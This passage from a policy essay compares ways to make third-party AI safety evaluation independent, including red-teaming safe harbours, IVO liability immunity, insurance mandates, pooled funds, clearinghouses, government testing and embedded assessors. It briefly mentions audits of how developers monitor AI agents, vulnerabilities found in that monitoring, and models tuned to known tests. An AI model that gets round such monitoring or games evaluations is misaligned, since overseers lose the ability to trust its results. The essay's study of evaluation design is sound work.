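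AI developers may not have needed to sue. Some contracts let them refuse permission to publish, and they can decline to share the next model. Both are cheaper than a lawsuit and attract less attention. An owner who wanted to sell a rejected painting had no such options, because the board's opinion was already hurting the painting's price.

### Safe harbours and the case against immunity

A safe harbour would remove the first of these risks, which comes from breaking the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close these researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could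 still block their work by closing their accounts.

The EU Code contains such a promise. Developers that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, but the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 working days. This protection is much stronger than OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, which set no such limit. Its weakness is that the developer publishes the criteria for choosing which evaluators get this access.

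Someone planning real misuse could pretend to be a researcher to get safe harbour protection. The conditions in the Code address most of this risk, and a company can still act against anyone who breaks them. A safe harbour for people who look for flaws doesn't protect anyone who approves a bad model.

The FRONTIER Act would give different and much broader protection. If a catastrophic risk materialised, people could sue the licensed IVO that had assessed the model only for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Anyone who sued would need "clear and convincing" evidence, and could not demand documents from the IVO until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance would be protected automatically.

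The exception is so narrow that some dishonest certifiers would escape liability to their victims. Suppose an IVO took a bribe to approve a model, which then carried out a cyberattack that cost businesses $2 billion but physically hurt nobody. As the bill is worded, the businesses could not recover anything from the IVO, though it could lose its licence and other laws might punish the bribe.

The immunity also seems to protect approvals better than refusals, although in art the legal danger lies mostly in refusing a work. The bill would protect an IVO from liability for approving a dangerous model. It does not clearly protect the IVO if a developer sues over a harsh report, for example one that delayed a release and cost the developer $500 million in sales, because that loss would not come from a catastrophe. If courts read the bill this way, an IVO that was unsure about a model would be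 legally safer approving it. New York's bill for art authenticators is better designed because it protects experts from owners who are unhappy with their opinions.

The usual objection to immunity, that certifiers are less careful if they never have to pay for their mistakes, is stronger the more money the certifier has. Suppose an IVO worth $20 million approves a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the IVO can't pay more than $20 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000. Another $100,000 of testing that halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected damage but save the IVO $10,000. A purely selfish IVO would skip the testing even if it were fully liable, so immunity would change little. A large accounting firm that could pay the whole $1 billion would do the testing if it were liable and might not if it were immune.

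Immunity therefore weakens the incentive to be careful more for big auditors than for small specialists, although the specialists need protection more. One bill could treat them differently, for instance by capping what a certifier owes for honest mistakes and leaving it fully liable for deliberate lies. A small IVO's main reason to be careful would then be the risk of losing its licence. That would cost it the same $20 million as a ruinous lawsuit, and the government could revoke the licence for a lenient verdict before anyone was hurt.

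## Proposed designs compared with the evidence

Existing and pending laws mostly leave the developer free to choose its certifier. Other proposals would change who pays the evaluator, who chooses it or who checks its work. Much of the evidence for judging these proposals comes from art authentication, factory emissions audits and bond ratings, so it matters how well the lessons from art apply to AI.

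### How far the comparison with art holds

An AI system can change the day after an evaluator approves it, whereas a painting's authorship never changes. If each monthly update had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, a system that was safe when certified would have a 22% chance of acquiring such a flaw within a year (1 − 0.98¹²). Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they describe companies switching to weaker versions of a model without notice when their computers are overloaded. They therefore want certificates to lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on no longer hold.

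Constant change in AI systems makes capture more likely because the developer keeps coming back as a customer. It also lets a lenient evaluator blame a later update if a certified system does harm. A connoisseur has no such excuse, because who painted a picture doesn't change. But a false certificate is worth less in AI, since a model may be obsolete in two years, while an attribution to Titian can raise a picture's price for generations. Each new release also gives another evaluator a chance to notice what the last one missed.

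Independent testers have more trouble getting access to AI systems than to artworks. The buyer of the forged Campendonk sent it to a laboratory without asking the artist's estate or the expert who had approved it. An AI evaluator needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, and because it will want that consent again next year, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Released models are a partial exception, since any of their millions of users may find a flaw. But those users can't observe how a company runs its AI agents internally, so they can't find flaws there.

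A collector who has paid millions for a fake has strong reason to investigate and sue. The people whom an unsafe AI system might hurt may never have heard of it, and none of them has enough at stake to pay for a second opinion. A captured certifier's verdict can therefore more easily go unchallenged. But the danger to the public also gives governments a reason to intervene that they lack in art. A legislature could order random inspections of AI developers, though it would be unlikely to order them for privately owned paintings.

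Forgers adapt to the tests they know about, for example by changing a pigment. AI developers can train a model on test questions, either on purpose or because the questions were on web pages they collected. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how this wears out a test. In their model, a question's power to tell good systems from better ones is

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how familiar developers or models have become with the question, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage. A question therefore loses value if it becomes too easy for the best models or if it leaks. If a test has ten questions of the right difficulty and leaks destroy 80% of the value of five of them, the test is worth only as much as six fresh questions.

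Even an honest and independent evaluator can get the wrong answer if a developer has tuned its system to the test. Such tuning is probably easier in AI than in art, because a developer can rehearse a known test thousands of times. The Warhol board's lawyer refused to give reasons because they would help forgers, and that argument is stronger for AI. But secrecy can also hide an examiner's bias. Esposito and Zhang suggest a sensible compromise of keeping the questions secret and publishing the procedures. Brundage and colleagues add that developers should promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and that auditors could plant marked data to check whether developers have broken that promise.

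Art authentication is therefore a fairly good guide to the effects of fees and of letting the seller pick the expert. But AI evaluators have hardly faced lawsuits, so the evidence from art overstates that danger. It also understates how much evaluators need to stay on good terms with the company.

### Who pays and who chooses

The main proposals differ most in who pays the evaluator and who selects it.

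| Design | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses it | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed organisations | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Lenient organisations win clients |
| Mandatory liability insurance | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | The insurer ignores losses above the policy limit |
| Pooled industry fund | Fund, out of developers' contributions | Fund | Contributors threaten to leave |
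| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, out of industry fees | Clearinghouse | Developers stay out, politicians interfere |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Government | Politicians interfere |
| Body that audits the auditors | No change | No change | Auditors still want to please clients |
| Embedded assessors | Developer or donors | Developer | Friendship, and fear of losing access |

### Licensed organisations that compete for fees

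Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* defends a model in which licensed IVOs compete to check whether AI systems meet a standard set by the government. A developer that passes gains public trust and a clearer legal position. The idea builds on *Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Clark. In Hadfield's version, as AI Frontiers describes it, developers must buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to account. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would judge. Dean Ball compares his own version to bank supervision.

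According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), outsiders have no independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones.

Licensing can block several of the five channels of influence. The government can forbid equity stakes, require to see reports before the developer edits them and, if the scheme is compulsory, make developers grant access. But the developer still chooses and pays the certifier. Gujarat's original pollution audits worked in much the same way, and few people trusted the results.

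Fathom wants the government to set safety outcomes, which limits how far an IVO can attract clients by lowering its standards. This works if the outcomes are defined precisely, but an IVO can leniently apply a standard like "no unacceptable risk of catastrophe". Fathom also insists that IVOs test the models themselves and not just review the company's paperwork. That is a good rule, because a narrow audit can change little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

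Fathom thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part better, and adds in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only the government can set baselines that bind everyone. So even the model's leading advocate doesn't rely heavily on competition for the risks where a lenient verdict would do the most damage. For those risks, a government could keep the licences and assign the IVOs itself.

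### Mandatory liability insurance

The AI Frontiers proposal would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that someone other than the developer loses money when a verdict is wrong. The insurer would assess the risk, collect a premium, and pay victims if something goes wrong, and it could also hire the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, but they call insurers "natural principals" for auditing because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately.

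Duveen's Paris staff recognised a false Vermeer when their firm was considering buying it. That is an encouraging precedent, but they told their colleagues and not the public. An insurer would likewise learn a lot about a developer's safety and have no obvious reason to publish it, so outsiders might see the premium at most.

The case for insurance rests on insurers' financial interest in preventing harm. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. One homeowner gains little from protecting the neighbours' houses, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. Insurers can also inspect clients, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs these benefits against moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Everyone agrees that insurers sometimes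 reduce harm overall, but Trout also lists failures, such as insurers that charged too little to win market share or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

An insurer also cares only about losses it has to pay. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the policy covers $300 million. The expected damage is $10 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $300,000. Extra testing that halved the risk would be worth $5 million to the public and $150,000 to the insurer. If the testing cost $1 million, the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

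Insurers sometimes prefer not to inspect their clients. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* gives a first-hand account of this from cyber insurance. An insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing can face a claim for professional negligence, so it is safer for the insurer not to look. Clients also resist sharing internal data because they fear that the insurer will use it against them in a dispute over a claim.

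The immediate difficulty is that insurers are backing away from AI. According to Tech Policy Press, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had reportedly asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, an American think tank. CSIS adds that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. A few specialist insurers do cover AI, usually up to $25–50 million per client.

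Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of clients at once. Fire insurance works because houses in different towns rarely burn down on the same night. CSIS is also uncomfortable with letting unelected private companies set public safety standards when they need only consider their own losses. It proposes licensing IVOs to address insurers' lack of information. Insurance would then depend on a trustworthy certifier, so it couldn't replace one.

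Trout responds that the mandate should be narrow, covering only catastrophic risks from a few leading developers. It should encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own, and bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that a mutual would enforce standards and review incidents because the AI companies' own money would be at stake. Each developer would indeed have reason to be strict with the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. But all of them would benefit from standards that are cheap to meet, and perhaps from standards that newcomers can't meet.

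Trout (2024) proposed a public alternative in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, priced according to its risk. This doesn't depend on private insurers taking part, but somebody still has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Trout and Dattani both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout states that the company did not fund the 2025 article.

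### A pooled industry fund

The simplest way to stop a developer from rewarding its own evaluator is to pay evaluators from a common pool. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their estimate, this would be $10–50 million per company, comparable to what a large American company pays its financial auditor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

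With central payment, an evaluator's fees no longer depend on any one developer. It also ends opinion shopping, as long as developers can't separately hire another evaluator and advertise the better verdict. The Gujarat trial supports the idea because central payment was part of the package that made auditors there much more honest, although the plants had no choice about taking part.

A voluntary fund would still depend on the industry as a whole. If five companies contributed equally and a harsh report drove one away, the fund would lose 20% of its money. Brundage and colleagues report that in other kinds of auditing, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

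The proposal includes some safeguards against this, namely civil society representation, a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The sanctions are weak because a voluntary fund can hardly punish a company for leaving. If a law fixed the contributions, a developer couldn't threaten to withhold its money, but it could still make access difficult for assessors.

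### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry, and decide who audits whom. The auditors would remain private. This proposal is the closest to what the economists tested in Gujarat.

A clearinghouse would weaken the influence of fees on auditors and deal with opinion shopping. Accreditation rules could also cover shareholdings and job moves. But the fee structure is opt-in, which is a serious gap if developers can also opt out of the audits. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out, so the audited companies could look safe while the most worrying one remained unexamined. A successful clearinghouse might make staying out embarrassing, but that is weaker pressure than a legal duty to be audited.

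The Federation also explains why the clearinghouse might struggle to stay neutral. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. *Loper Bright* ended a rule that courts should defer to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation concludes that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the neutral technical work themselves. That keeps politicians further from the tests, but whoever controls the clearinghouse also controls which auditors get work, and an auditor that annoyed the administration might stop getting any.

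Interference would be easier to spot if a clearinghouse published its method of assignment and drew names at random from the qualified auditors. However, Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. After excluding auditors with conflicts of interest or the wrong expertise, the clearinghouse might have one or two names left to draw from.

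### Government testing

A government can also do the testing itself. Taxpayers pay, the developer has no say in who tests its models, and officials receive the results directly. The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by both as examples of testers getting deeper access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Developers have largely granted this access voluntarily, so government testers, too, have had to stay on good terms with them.

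Governments are also well placed to keep their tests secret. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a voluntary American programme that tests models in an isolated environment on data kept from their developers. The programme's first three tasks involve analysing images, so it doesn't address dangerous abilities. But the same set-up would make it much harder to tune a system to a safety test.

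Public funding removes the fee and makes shareholdings easy to ban, but a tester on a government salary may still hope for a much better-paid job at an AI company. Public funding also creates a political conflict of interest. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays them, or it may have a quarrel with a particular company. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration may have had good security reasons, but a testing body under it would find it hard to convince people that a harsh verdict on Anthropic was purely technical.

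Politicians can influence testers without changing any verdicts. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, and an administration that can redefine an institute's purpose can also decide which dangers it looks for. Governments also publish little about their tests, though Brundage and colleagues single out the British institute for sharing more than most.

Supporters of government testing can point out that only a state can compel a company to give testers access. Political pressure would also matter less if several governments tested the same model, since they would rarely all want the same result. Ten members of an international network, including Britain, the United States and the European Commission, have already set out to run joint tests.

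### A body that audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit that supervises AI auditors, with standards that governments approve. It would accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

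This design deters false audits by making exposure more likely. The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, so all five channels would remain. In the earlier example, a selfish certifier with $20 million of future business resisted a $5 million temptation only if exposure was at least 25% likely. Suppose the supervisor repeats some audits with the same access and detects a false one 80% of the time. It would have to repeat about 31% of all audits to make cheating unprofitable (0.25 ÷ 0.8). If it repeated only 10%, exposure would be 8% likely, and the auditor would have to face a loss of $62.5 million to be deterred. Its future business is worth $42.5 million less than that.

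Repeating audits can also catch sincere bias. It would show how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which Brundage and colleagues want to measure and nobody knows at present.

The PCAOB's record is mixed. Brundage and colleagues report that its inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for box-ticking and lax attention to detail. This could mean that inspection works, since it finds the problems, or that it hasn't fixed them in twenty years. Companies still pay their own auditors, which I expect causes some of these problems.

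A supervisor can also be captured. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose funding it from several sources, letting more than one government appoint and remove board members, and putting many outsiders on the board. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is believable, but METR no longer accepts such donations.

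### Assessors embedded inside developers

Embedding changes how much an evaluator can see, whereas the other designs mostly change who pays or supervises the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees who assess similar risks. They argue that outsiders can't properly judge how a company monitors its own AI agents without seeing the live systems.

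The first trials partly support the proposed designs. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

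Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors with the inspectors who visit nuclear plants, banks and meat plants. AI assessors lack the legal mandate that stops a bank from sending its examiner away, so a developer can end a pilot whenever it chooses. Developers can also weaken their promises. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge its chief executive had made in September.

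Embedding therefore gives evaluators better access, but they depend on the developer for it just as much as before. It can also worsen the conflict of interest created by job prospects, since assessors spend months among potential employers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left or are discussing a job. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during an assessment of the company, and the correct answer on the form was still "No". The paper cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

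Conflicts can also make an evaluator too harsh. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a rival of OpenAI partly owns a company that is examining OpenAI's models. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it.

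Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with the company allowed to remove only sensitive information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body. The proposal also calls for continuous assessments, because AI systems change so fast. Continuous assessment seems to suit the technology, but it gives assessors and company staff more time to become friends. Rotating individual assessors while keeping the programme running would help, and so would having a clearinghouse choose them.

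### One unsafe system under two arrangements

A worked example shows how much difference selection and back-checks could make. The probabilities are invented, and the Gujarat results suggest only the direction of the differences between the two arrangements. In the example, an AI system has a dangerous flaw. The usual tests have a 15% chance of missing the flaw, in which case every evaluator passes the system. If the tests reveal it, an evaluator may still explain it away.

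Under developer-pays, the evaluator wants to be hired again and explains the flaw away 20% of the time. The developer can keep a bad verdict secret and try up to three evaluators, who decide independently. The probability that at least one explains the flaw away is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. The probability that the system gets a public pass is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.488, or about 56%.

Under central assignment, a public body picks one evaluator and pays a fixed fee. The evaluator has less reason to please the developer and explains the flaw away only 5% of the time. A second team then repeats a random fifth of the tests and reports what it finds. If the flaw shows up in four tests, the second team has a 41% chance of repeating none of them (0.8⁴). The chance of a false pass is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.41, or about 17%.

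| | Developer-pays | Central assignment with back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss the flaw entirely | 15% | 15% |
| An evaluator explains away a flaw the tests found | 20% | 5% |
| Evaluators the developer can try | Up to three | One |
| Back-checks miss a flaw that the evaluator explained away | No back-checks | 41% |
| Unsafe system gets a public pass | 56% | 17% |

Much of the improvement comes from ending opinion shopping. A developer that could try only one evaluator would get a false pass 32% of the time, even if it still chose and paid that evaluator. Central assignment without back-checks would lower that to 19%, and back-checks would lower it only about two more points by catching errors directly. But evaluators may stay careful partly because they know somebody might repeat their work. If they went back to explaining away 20% of flaws once the back-checks stopped, the false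 pass rate would return to 32%.

Almost all of the remaining 17% comes from flaws that the tests can't find, and changing who pays doesn't help with those. Assigned evaluators might miss more flaws if the clearinghouse chose people with less expertise than the developer would have hired. Central assignment would still do better than letting developers pay and shop around for evaluators, unless the assigned evaluators' tests missed the flaw more than 56% of the time. If the developer would instead have honestly hired a single good evaluator, that threshold falls to about 31%. Developers are therefore right to worry about incompetent evaluators, but the answer is to accredit evaluators carefully rather than let developers choose them.

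The example assumes that evaluators get the same access in both arrangements, which only a legal duty could guarantee. It also leaves out safe systems that fail by mistake. If an honest evaluator wrongly fails one safe system in ten, a developer with a safe system and three tries will almost always get a pass, while one with a single assigned evaluator will be wrongly failed 10% of the time. A right of appeal to a second assigned evaluator would correct most of these mistakes. Both verdicts would have to be public, because otherwise developers could use appeals to shop for a pass.
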